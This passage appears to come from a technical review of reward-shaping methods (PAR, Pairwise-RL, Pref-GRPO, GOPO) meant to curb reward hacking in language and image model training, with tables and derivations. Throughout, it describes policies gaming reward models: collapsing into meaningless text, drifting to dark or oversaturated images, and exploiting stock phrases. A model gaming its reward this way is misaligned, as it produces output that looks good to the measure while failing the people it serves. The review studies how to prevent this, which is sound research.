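Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the candidate beats one reference answer. The PAR reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the candidate's average chance of beating an answer from the starting model. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, whereas log σ is bounded only from above. For a margin of −10, σ is about 0.00005 and log σ is about −10.

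The slope of the sigmoid determines how much an extra point of score raises the reward. It is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. The policy starts out as the model that generated the references, so early margins cluster around zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

Fu and colleagues argue for a bounded reward mainly because of how PPO's value function learns. It minimises squared errors, so a few very large rewards can distort its estimates, and bad estimates produce bad advantages. To support this, they prove that the variance of the discounted sum of rewards is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount per token. Their experiments use γ = 0.999, which makes the bound one million, too loose to be of almost any use. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, and this simpler fact supports their argument better.

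### The main experiment

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Their reward model matched about 70 per cent of the preferences in the test set. They then ran PPO for one epoch (one pass through the prompts) with a KL coefficient of 0.005. For PAR, they used ten reference answers per prompt.

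They evaluated with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model (here DeepSeek-V3) compares two models' answers. The win rates below are against the starting model and are statistically corrected for length. On MT-Bench, a separate test that scores conversations out of ten, the starting model scored 4.56. The starting model's AlpacaEval answers averaged 899 in length.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate, % | MT-Bench | Average length |
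|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.10 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.00 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid of the margin | 47.56 | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Score from WARM, a reward model with averaged weights | 60.67 | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Min-max scaling | 66.98 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.81 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

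A model that wins only one in a thousand comparisons against the version it was trained from has broken down. When asked to draft slides on chips in aerospace, one policy trained on raw scores produced a meaningless string of grand technical words, even though the reward model's score had kept rising during training.

The gap between 0.10 and 70.81 exaggerates what PAR contributes, though. All these figures come from the end of the epoch, long after the raw-score run had collapsed, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. PAR mainly makes the good period last longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The KL penalty was also weak. In a separate test with raw scores, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate.

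### How much the reference contributes

Results from min-max scaling cast doubt on the idea that PAR works because it compares answers. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far in training and divides by the range so far. It uses no reference answer, and because it treats all prompts alike, the differences between prompt-level offsets stay in the reward. With one run of each method, it still came within four points of PAR. If a method that keeps these offsets does nearly as well, removing them can't be the main reason for PAR's success.

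Min-max scaling and PAR both produce a small, bounded reward. Fu and colleagues also tested a bound alone by capping raw scores at a fixed value, such as 5.0, and found that lower caps reduced reward hacking.

The size of the reward may matter as much as the bound. Smaller rewards make the KL penalty relatively stronger: if the scores have ranged over 20 points, min-max scaling makes a KL coefficient of 0.005 equivalent to 0.1. PAR also shrinks the rewards. When the margin is near zero, it reduces any difference in score to a quarter, which is like making the KL coefficient four times as large, and this multiple grows with the margin. Clipping, which failed completely, doesn't shrink scores that fall within its limits. Those limits also follow the running mean, so the upper limit rises with the policy's scores. The benchmark results don't include a run with raw scores and a properly tuned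 KL penalty, which would be the fairest comparison.

The reference does make a difference once there is a curve. Fu and colleagues tried several S-shaped functions with and without centring, and the centred versions consistently had higher win rates. PAR with a single reference did about as well as PAR with ten, and much better than σ(r) with none. Suppose two answers score 7 and 6 on a prompt where the starting model's answers also score about 6. Without centring, their rewards are almost the same, at 0.9991 and 0.9975. With centring, they are 0.73 and 0.50. If the prompt had a lower offset, the uncentred curve would separate the same two answers well. Subtracting the reference score puts the steep part of the curve near the starting model's typical score on each prompt.

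Centring and bounding the reward are not enough to prevent reward hacking. One of the functions was a steep sigmoid shifted three points to the right, which gave very little reward until an answer scored well above the reference. The model trained with it learned slowly at first, then its reward rose abruptly and it ended up reward hacking.

When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second epoch, PAR's win rate stayed high while those of its closest competitors, min-max scaling and WARM, declined. This is the best evidence that the reference helps beyond the effect of bounding the reward, although it could also mean that PAR's curve happens to flatten sooner.

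### Results without a value function

If PAR works by keeping the value function stable, it should help GRPO less, because GRPO has no value function. Fu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preferences, using GPT-5-nano as the judge. They also tested A2C, an older algorithm related to PPO that has a value function.

With a value function, the benefit was often large. Under PPO, the raw-score run for Gemma2-9B collapsed to a win rate of zero while PAR remained stable. Under A2C, Gemma2-2B ended at 0.40 with raw scores and about 0.74 with PAR. (Llama3.1-8B was stable under A2C either way.)

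The results under GRPO were mixed. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the reward model's score kept rising. The two measures also diverged with PAR, but the win rate ended near 0.62. DPO, which has no reward model to exploit, reached about 0.74. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was 0.81 with PAR and 0.84 with raw scores. The two Gemma models showed only mild reward hacking late in training, with or without PAR.

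Fu and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, but another difference between GRPO and PPO would also weaken PAR. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which largely undoes the saturation. For three candidates with margins of 4, 5 and 6, PAR gives rewards of 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which leaves almost nothing to gain. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.0065, giving advantages of −1.36, +0.36 and +1.00. With raw margins they would be −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the policy update is nearly as strong as if PAR had never flattened the rewards. Running PAR with Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, would show which explanation is right.

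### Tricks the reference doesn't have

The reference answer comes from the model before training and has the same prompt-level offset as every later answer. At the start of training, the response-dependent errors of the two answers are also alike on average, because both answers come from the same model. Later, the policy learns to use phrases or formats that the reward model overrates. The reference answer doesn't have them, so the difference between the errors grows and makes up more of the margin. Comparing with a fixed reference doesn't cancel this error, as comparing two new answers would if both used the same phrase or format.

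Fu and colleagues' calibration test fits this account. They compared the reward model's estimate of the chance that an answer beats the reference with the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two moved together up to an estimate of about 0.8, a margin of only 1.4 points, and the relationship weakened above that.

Saturation shrinks the reward gained from a trick but never eliminates it, because the sigmoid rises everywhere. Suppose a stock phrase adds 1.5 to the score. For an answer that scores the same as the reference, the phrase raises the PAR reward from 0.50 to 0.82. For an answer already 4 points ahead, it raises the reward from 0.982 to 0.996, a gain about 23 times smaller.

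Small gains in reward can add up over a long run because their effect depends on their size relative to the KL penalty. With β = 0.005, as in the main experiment, the gap between rewards of 0.99 and 0.999 becomes 0.009/0.005 = 1.8, so the best policy multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by e^1.8, or about six. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that reshaping the reward can't withstand very aggressive optimisation, and recommends combining it with limits on how far the policy may drift.

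Saturation also limits the reward for real improvements. If a policy's answers to some prompts become much better than its starting model's, PAR adds hardly any reward for improving them further.

### A stronger reference and a judge that sees both answers

One way to postpone saturation is to choose a better reference. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, do this in a method called Pairwise-RL, which they developed at ByteDance. They also replace the two separate scores with a single judgment. A language model reads the prompt, the candidate y and the reference y*, and answers yes or no to the question of which is better. Training maximises the average of

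p(y beats y* | x) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Such a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, and Xu and colleagues correct for this twice. When they train the judge, they show it every pair in both orders and add a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two probabilities it gives for the same answer winning, with a weight of 0.1. During reinforcement learning, they average the two orders:

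reward = ½ · [p(yes, y is better than y*) + p(no, y* is not better than y)]

An answer identical to its reference therefore receives exactly 0.5. On Xu and colleagues' own test data, the judge chose correctly in 69.5 per cent of pairs, against 65.8 per cent for a reward model that scores answers one at a time. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the figures were 74.4 and 70.9 per cent.

They then trained a model with 70 billion parameters. It scored 52.3 overall on an internal test, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. On public benchmarks it gained 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, and 3.0 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but lost 1.5 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning mainly to less reward hacking. The comparison can't establish that, since Pairwise-RL changed both the reward model and the form of the reward.

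To produce the reference, which Xu and colleagues call the "ground truth", the starting model writes n answers to each prompt and an ordinary reward model picks the one with the highest score. No human writes or checks it. In tests on a smaller model, the overall result rose from 39.2 with a single unselected answer to 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. Xu and colleagues suspect that with so many answers to choose from, the reward model starts to pick ones it overrates. Even using the worst of five gave 40.1, better than a single random answer. They attribute this to selection making the references more consistent across prompts, so that a given win probability means roughly the same thing for each prompt.

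The reference also complicates the value function, which has to predict the probability of beating an answer that isn't in the policy's input. When Xu and colleagues included the reference in the value function's input, scores rose from 36.8 to 39.5 on reasoning and from 15.8 to 18.9 on coding.

### References that change during training

If a frozen reference lacks the policy's new tricks, it can be updated during training. *OneReward* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an image editor against the output of a reference model. The paper notes that a weak reference makes the comparisons too easy and invites reward hacking, so it updates the reference model as a moving average of the policy. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and draws the reference at random from the current group of answers. A candidate gets +1 if a pairwise judge prefers it to the reference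 and −1 otherwise.

While a trick is spreading, answers that use it beat references that don't. Once every answer uses it, a reference from the same policy does too, so the trick no longer gives an advantage. Updating the reference therefore removes the reward for pushing an established trick further, but not the reward for adopting it. Jia and colleagues report less reward hacking than with an ordinary reward model, though their baseline also used a different kind of judge.

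Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that the references should stay fixed because a standard that moves with the policy is unstable. They train with GRPO, and a candidate's reward is the number of reference answers it beats according to a pairwise judge. With their larger judge, this method had a win rate of 39.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, while comparing the candidates with one another gave 38.7. With the smaller judge, fixed references gave 35.8 per cent and comparing candidates gave 36.4, so the results don't settle which method is better. Adding references helped at first, but performance levelled off or fell slightly with as many as 256.

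Counting wins also gives the same reward to all candidates that beat every reference. If the whole group does so, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing more from the prompt, whether the candidates won through quality or by exploiting the reward model. Under PAR, a candidate that is far ahead can still earn slightly more by extending its lead, and GRPO magnifies the difference when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

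## Win rates in image generation: Pref-GRPO

Reward hacking is easy to see in text-to-image models, because the trait that earns the reward appears in the image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image generator, on the scores of two reward models. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, they became severely oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160. The scores kept rising in both runs. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes the same pattern, with artefacts and oversaturated colours late in training, as a general problem of such methods.

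Both runs used Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generators. A generator such as FLUX.1-dev refines random noise into an image, over 25 steps in these runs. The steps are normally deterministic, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness to them to produce a group of different images from the same prompt and initial noise. The reward model scores each finished image, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages as it does for text.

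Pref-GRPO keeps this procedure but replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of comparisons within its group that it wins.

### Illusory advantage

Reward models often give nearly identical scores to images generated from the same prompt. The standard deviation of the group's scores is then very small, and GRPO turns trivial score differences into large advantages when it divides by it. Wang and colleagues call the result an illusory advantage and consider it a root cause of reward hacking.

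*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches a text. One group of images scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and another scores 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The gaps in the second group are a tenth as large and may be only noise, yet both groups get advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two candidates, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores.

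Wang and colleagues explain the damage by showing that the gradient contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. But the gradient also contains the gaps between the scores, which shrink along with σ, so the squares of a group's G advantages always add up to G. A near-tied group therefore pushes the policy just as hard as other groups do, not harder, though it should push much less.

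How much harm this does depends on how much of the small gaps is noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, it makes up about 1 per cent of the variance in a group whose true differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half in a group where they have a standard deviation of 0.01. The division gives both groups equal weight.

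A reward model's bias pushes in the same direction every time, so it doesn't average out over many groups as random noise does. If eight images are equally good and differ only in how dark they are, a reward model with a slight preference for dark images will rank them by darkness. After the division, the policy learns to make darker images as strongly as it would learn from a real difference in quality. This is the most plausible link between illusory advantage and the drift toward dark images.

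### The method and its results

For a group of G images, the win rate of image i is

w_i = [1/(G − 1)] · Σ 1(image i beats image j), summed over the other images j

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight, so an image that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7. GRPO's division by the standard deviation stays in place.

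The judge is UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that compares two images and writes out its reasoning before choosing one. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how the developers trained the model to reason step by step about several aspects of an image.

All runs used the same 5,000 training prompts. The main test was UniGenBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from 600 other prompts. Each prompt comes with one to five requirements, such as the number of objects or the words on a sign, and the model Gemini 2.5 Pro classifies whether an image meets each one. In a sample of 400 of these classifications, 83 per cent matched the majority judgment of five human annotators. GenEval and T2I-CompBench are older tests of whether images contain what the prompt asks for.

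| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| HPSv2 score plus CLIP score | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

Pref-GRPO beat the best pointwise run by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. Its largest gains were in rendering text, from 34.44 to 47.13, and in logical reasoning, from 32.05 to 44.09. It also had the highest scores on four automatic measures of image quality, and its sample images show neither the dark style nor the oversaturation.

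### Win rates also enlarge near-ties

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates prevent illusory advantages because they spread the rewards across the whole range from 0 to 1, which increases the standard deviation. But this also widens the gaps between the rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase. The first row below shows this for four nearly tied images, whose win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

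| Scores | Advantages from scores | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10, 3.11, 3.12, 3.13 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 3.10, 3.11, 3.12, 3.50 | −0.64, −0.58, −0.52, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

In the second row, one image stands out and the other three are nearly tied. The scores reflect this, so GRPO treats the three weaker images almost alike. When the judge's choices form a consistent order, win rates are just ranks on another scale, so they space these three images evenly. The third image even gets a positive advantage, though it scores only 0.02 higher than the worst. Win rates therefore still enlarge near-ties, including in groups where the scores did not.

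Win rates do limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, a single image with an exceptional score can get an advantage of up to 2.65 from scores but only 1.53 from win rates. If exceptional scores tend to come from images that exploit a flaw in the reward model, this limit slows the exploitation.

A pairwise judge could reveal that a group is nearly tied by making inconsistent choices. It might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which gives all three a win rate of one half. If every comparison among eight images were a coin toss, the typical spread of the win rates would be about 58 per cent of the spread from a consistent order. But Pref-GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the win rates, which removes the difference in spread that would have indicated a near-tie.

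The pointwise runs may not have divided by the group's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues' formula does, but *CANDOR* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. With that divisor, Sun and colleagues' second group would get advantages a tenth as large as the first group's. If the pointwise runs used the code unchanged, they had no illusory advantage of the kind described, and switching to win rates would have given near-tied groups more weight.

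### Removing the division

Leaving out the division tests the diagnosis more directly. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *GARDO* with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, another image generator. They trained it to render text correctly, with rewards from a text-recognition program, and then measured image qualities that the training didn't reward.

| Training | Text accuracy | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
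|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 8.11 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 8.32 |
| GRPO without the division, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 9.89 |

Leaving out the division barely reduced text accuracy and recovered about half of the loss on the aesthetic score, a third on ImageReward and an eighth on HPSv3. Adding a small KL penalty restored all three to at least their original level but lowered text accuracy somewhat. He and colleagues conclude that removing the division helps but is not enough. But their experiment may understate the effect of removing it, because a text-recognition program doesn't produce the tightly clustered scores that the diagnosis is about.

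Sun and colleagues went further by shrinking small advantages. They subtract the group mean, raise the size of each difference to a power greater than 1, and divide by the standard deviation of the batch. Training FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores changed its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54 with an ordinary GRPO method and to 0.67 with theirs. Win rates enlarge the advantages that near-ties produce, yet Wang and colleagues also report less reward hacking on the same generator, so the weight of near-ties can't explain both results.

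In language training, removing the division has helped in some settings and hurt in others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* found that removing it improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement without the division when rewards are graded, and *Part I* (2025) found training more stable without it when rewards are highly concentrated.

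By contrast, *GDPO* (2026) combined a reward for correct tool calls with one for correct formatting. With ordinary GRPO, a small language model formatted an average of 76 per cent of its outputs correctly over five runs, but without the division it formatted none correctly.

Small differences in reward can also reflect real differences in quality. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) describes a driving model whose reward differs by about 0.02 when two planned paths differ in error by 10 centimetres, and by 1 when they differ by more than 5 metres. Dividing by the standard deviation helped the model learn from small improvements. The division is useful when small gaps reflect quality and harmful when they reflect noise or bias, and the size of the gaps alone doesn't show which they reflect.

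Clipping may also be a separate weakness in image training. According to *GRPO-Guard* (2025) and *UniGRPO* (2026), it often fails to restrain overconfident updates towards high-scoring images because the importance ratios are distributed differently in this setting. Both methods rescale the ratios and leave the scores unchanged. If this explanation is right, a lower limit on advantages would help for reasons unrelated to near-ties.

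### The same reward model with win rates

Pref-GRPO differs from the pointwise runs in using win rates and a different judge. To separate the effects of these two changes, Wang and colleagues ran an ablation in which UnifiedReward still scored each image on its own, and they computed win rates by comparing the scores.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
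|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, win rates from scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, win rates (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Judging by the sample images, the drift toward darker images eased substantially. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relative objective is the "key stabilizing factor" and that the pairwise judge strengthens it.

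On UniGenBench, however, most of the improvement came from the pairwise judge. Switching to win rates added 0.70 points, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14. The relative objective alone therefore accounts for 12 per cent of the improvement over pointwise training on this benchmark, and for 17 to 50 per cent on the other five measures. Even the 0.70 points are uncertain, because Wang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between runs, and the untrained FLUX.1-dev scored 61.30 in this comparison but 60.97 in their larger table of image generators.

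Their conclusion is better supported for the dark style than for the benchmarks, because both runs used the same reward model and only the form of the reward changed. It is less clear why the change helped. UnifiedReward's preference for dark images is a response-dependent error, and turning its scores into win rates doesn't change which image ranks first. Wang and colleagues object that clipping large advantages only weakens the updates and leaves the policy optimizing unreliable scores, but the same objection applies to win rates computed from those scores.

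The limit on outliers could explain the improvement if the darkest images had exceptional scores. The different weighting of groups could explain it if the code divided by the standard deviation of the batch. In either case, the policy would still learn to make darker images, but more slowly.

Coarse ratings also give a reason to expect little difference between the two runs. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that UnifiedReward gives only whole-number ratings when it scores single images. If a group contains just two different ratings, say six 3s and two 4s, scores and win rates produce the same advantages. However, Wang and colleagues describe the scores as tightly clustered, so they may have used a version with finer ratings.

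The automatic measures are little help in judging reward hacking. The run trained to maximise UnifiedReward's scores ended with the lowest UnifiedReward score of the three trained models, whereas a model that had exploited the reward model more than the others should have had the highest. The HPSv2 run produced oversaturated images but still beat the untrained model on all four measures of image quality. These measures evidently miss faults that are visible in the images, so the case for less reward hacking depends on the images themselves.

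### What the pairwise judge contributes

Most of the improvement came with UnifiedReward-Think, and later results suggest that the quality of the judge matters a great deal. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with six reward models in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, a paper with the same lead author as Pref-GRPO. They also measured how often each reward model picks the better image in pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2. A different model graded UniGenBench this time, and FLUX.1-dev scored 59.39 before this training.

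| Reward model | Judged during training | Correct choices, % | UniGenBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Single images | 55.0 | 57.77 |
| PickScore | Single images | 57.6 | 58.63 |
| HPSv3 | Single images | 58.5 | 57.98 |
| UnifiedReward | Single images | 60.0 | 60.87 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Pairs | 66.0 | 68.89 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | Pairs | 69.2 | 73.95 |

The result after training rises almost in step with the accuracy of the reward model. The new judge, UnifiedReward-Flex, also supplied separate win rates for aspects such as aesthetics. Training on its overall win rate alone, as in Pref-GRPO, reached 71.13, which is 2.24 points more than with UnifiedReward-Think. Switching to a better pairwise judge therefore gained three times as much as replacing scores with win rates did in the ablation.

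A better reward model can make a large difference without comparing images in pairs. Su and colleagues trained two reward models that score single images, one on ordinary human preferences and the other also on examples that pair an image with a correct and an incorrect description. Both predicted human preferences with 66.3 per cent accuracy, but the second was better at recognising positions and counting objects. When the team used the first to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image generator's GenEval score fell from about 46 per cent early in training to 39 per cent. With the second, it rose to 61.5 per cent.

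This fits Pref-GRPO's gains, which were largest for text and logical reasoning. A judge must be able to read a sign in an image to reward its correct spelling.

UnifiedReward-Think differs from UnifiedReward in at least two ways that could matter: it receives both images together, and it reasons before it decides. Receiving both might help by resolving ties, as it did in Landesberg's experiments. Two further runs would separate these effects. One could use UnifiedReward as a pairwise judge that doesn't reason at length, since it can compare pairs as well as score single images (*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, 2025). The other could use a reward model that reasons but scores images one at a time, like the one described in *Think Before You Score* (2026). UnifiedReward-Think would be a poor substitute there because it was trained only on pairs. When Su and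 colleagues had it rate single images, it predicted human preferences less well than CLIP, a much older model.

Better reward models don't end reward hacking, however. *DiT-Reward* (2026) trained an image generator with Flow-GRPO on its new reward model, which scores single images, and the generator's score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. Eventually faces and objects became frontal and rigid, and invented details accumulated. The same happened with the other reward model the paper tried.

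### Random errors in the comparisons

To test how a faulty judge affects Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues reversed each comparison with 10 per cent probability. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 achieved with pointwise training. The GenEval score fell only from 70.53 to 70.12.

El Mansouri and colleagues' formula for random flips predicts this small loss. With both error rates at 0.1, an image with a true win rate of w gets 0.1 + 0.8w on average, and GRPO largely undoes the shift and the scaling. The remaining noise is random and averages out over many groups, because each reversal was independent of the others and of what the images looked like.

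A biased judge might also get 10 per cent of the comparisons wrong, but if its errors always favoured the darker image, they would not average out. The experiment does not test this kind of error, which is the kind that matters for reward hacking, and pairwise judges have systematic biases of their own.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a CLIP score to the win rate. This raised UniGenBench to 70.02 and GenEval to 71.26, slightly lowered all four measures of image quality, and caused no obvious reward hacking. They think the win rate stabilises the added score. If they just summed the two rewards, a simpler explanation is that the CLIP score would have had little effect except between images with equal win rates. Neighbouring win rates in a group of eight differ by 1/7, or about 0.14, while CLIP scores for the same prompt often differ by only 0.01.

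### Cost

A group of eight images contains 28 pairs, and a group of 16 contains 120. Wang and colleagues measured how long it took to compute the rewards for one training step with four groups, using four GPUs for the reward model.

| Images per group | Requests, single scores | Time | Requests, pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

The 112 requests for groups of eight are exactly enough to judge each pair once, so the judge sees each pair in only one order. Judging both orders, as Xu and colleagues' Pairwise-RL did, would double the number of requests.

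He and colleagues criticise Pref-GRPO because it needs more requests than pointwise training and depends on a reward model that can compare images. Computing win rates from single scores avoids both problems, since it needs no extra requests and works with any reward model. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend it to developers who have only scores.

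## Ranks in place of scores in language training: GOPO and RLRR

When win rates come from a single reward model's scores, they are ranks on another scale. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, train language models on ranks directly. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), keeps the rest of GRPO and changes only the advantage. It sorts the G answers to a prompt by score and gives the answer in place ρ, counting from the top, an advantage of

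A = 2 − (ρ − 1) · 4/(G − 1)

The highest-scoring answer gets +2, the lowest gets −2, and the rest fall at equal intervals between them. In a group of eight, each answer gets 0.57 more than the next one down, whether the two scores differ by 0.01 or by 10.

### Order and gaps

Choi and colleagues argue that a reward model orders answers better than it measures the gaps between them, because it learns from choices between pairs. The right order is enough for picking the best of several answers, as Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Any increasing function of the true reward would pick the same answer.

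Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, explain why the gaps between scores might be too large. If an annotator chose one answer over another and the reward model scores the chosen answer higher by δ, the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is log(1 + e^−δ). This loss keeps falling as δ grows, so training always pushes the two scores further apart. Disagreement among annotators would limit the gap. If 73 per cent of them preferred the first answer, for example, the average loss would be lowest at about δ = 1. But preference datasets usually compare each answer only once, so a flexible reward model can become overconfident about the pairs it has learned.

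The gap between two scores indicates how far to trust their order. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 3 means a 95 per cent chance that a person prefers the higher-scored answer, and a lead of 0.1 means a 52.5 per cent chance. GOPO treats both leads alike when the answers are adjacent in the ranking. Ranks therefore amplify noise in near-ties, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. Choi and colleagues see amplifying "small but reliable ordinal differences" as a strength, but by the reward model's estimate, the small differences are the least reliable.

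### What ranks ignore

Ranks cancel more kinds of error than GRPO's subtraction and division do. If a reward model's score is h(q), where q is the answer's true quality and h is any strictly increasing function, sorting by score gives the same order as sorting by quality. This holds even if h stretches the top of the scale, compresses the bottom, or differs from prompt to prompt.

| Error in a prompt's scores | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided by standard deviation | Ranks |
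|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount added to every score | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Every score multiplied by the same positive factor | Changes advantages | No effect | No effect |
| Any other distortion that preserves the order | Changes advantages | Changes advantages | No effect |
| A bonus that changes the order | Changes advantages | Changes advantages | Changes advantages |

The idea comes from evolution strategies, which search for a good solution by sampling a batch of candidates, measuring how well each performs, and sampling the next batch closer to the best ones. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) replaces each measurement with a weight that depends only on its rank, so changing the measurements without changing their order doesn't affect the search. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) lists ranks and standardised scores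 as the two usual options in this field.

The practical difference appears when a group contains an outlier. The table below compares a group whose scores run evenly from 1 to 8 with one whose top score is 40 instead of 8.

| Place | Even scores | GRPO | One extreme score | GRPO | GOPO, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +1.53 | 40 | +2.61 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 7 | +1.09 | 7 | −0.12 | +1.43 |
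| 3 | 6 | +0.65 | 6 | −0.21 | +0.86 |
| 4 | 5 | +0.22 | 5 | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.22 | 4 | −0.37 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.65 | 3 | −0.46 | −0.86 |
| 7 | 2 | −1.09 | 2 | −0.54 | −1.43 |
| 8 | 1 | −1.53 | 1 | −0.62 | −2.00 |

The extreme score doesn't change GOPO's advantages, but under GRPO it gives every other answer a negative advantage, including the second best. It also shrinks the gap between the advantages of the second- and eighth-ranked answers from 2.62 to 0.50, so the policy learns little about which of those seven answers are better.

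*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) measured this effect on saved rewards. Adding four standard deviations to one score made GRPO's divisor about seven times as large and left the other answers with 14.5 per cent of their original contrast. The paper's remedy, which limits each score's influence without discarding the gaps between scores, preserved 52.9 per cent of that contrast.

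Whether GOPO's advantages are better than GRPO's depends on why the answer scored 40. If it really is far better than the rest, it deserves the extra weight GRPO gives it. If it is the worst of the eight and got its score through a trick, GOPO still gives it +2 and moves each of the others down one place. Using ranks only reduces its share of the group's total squared advantage, from 85 per cent under GRPO to 29 per cent under GOPO.

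Ranking does not limit the effect of small biases in this way. Suppose eight answers are almost equally good and four of them begin with a stock phrase that earns a bonus of 0.1. If the other differences in score are smaller than that, those four take the top four places, with an average advantage of +1.14, and the other four average −1.14. A bonus of 10 would have the same effect. With the bonus of 0.1, subtracting the mean score without dividing by the standard deviation would have given averages of about +0.05 and −0.05.

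Ranks also remove the saturation that Fu and colleagues built into PAR. Their sum of sigmoids increases with the score, which preserves the order of the answers, so GOPO computes the same advantages from PAR rewards as from raw scores. The top answer gets +2 no matter how far the whole group's scores exceed those of the reference answers.

### Why ranks and win rates are equivalent

If there are no ties, the answer in place ρ beats the G − ρ answers below it, out of G − 1 comparisons. Its win rate is therefore

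w = (G − ρ)/(G − 1)

Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 2 gives

4w − 2 = [4(G − ρ) − 2(G − 1)]/(G − 1) = (2G + 2 − 4ρ)/(G − 1)

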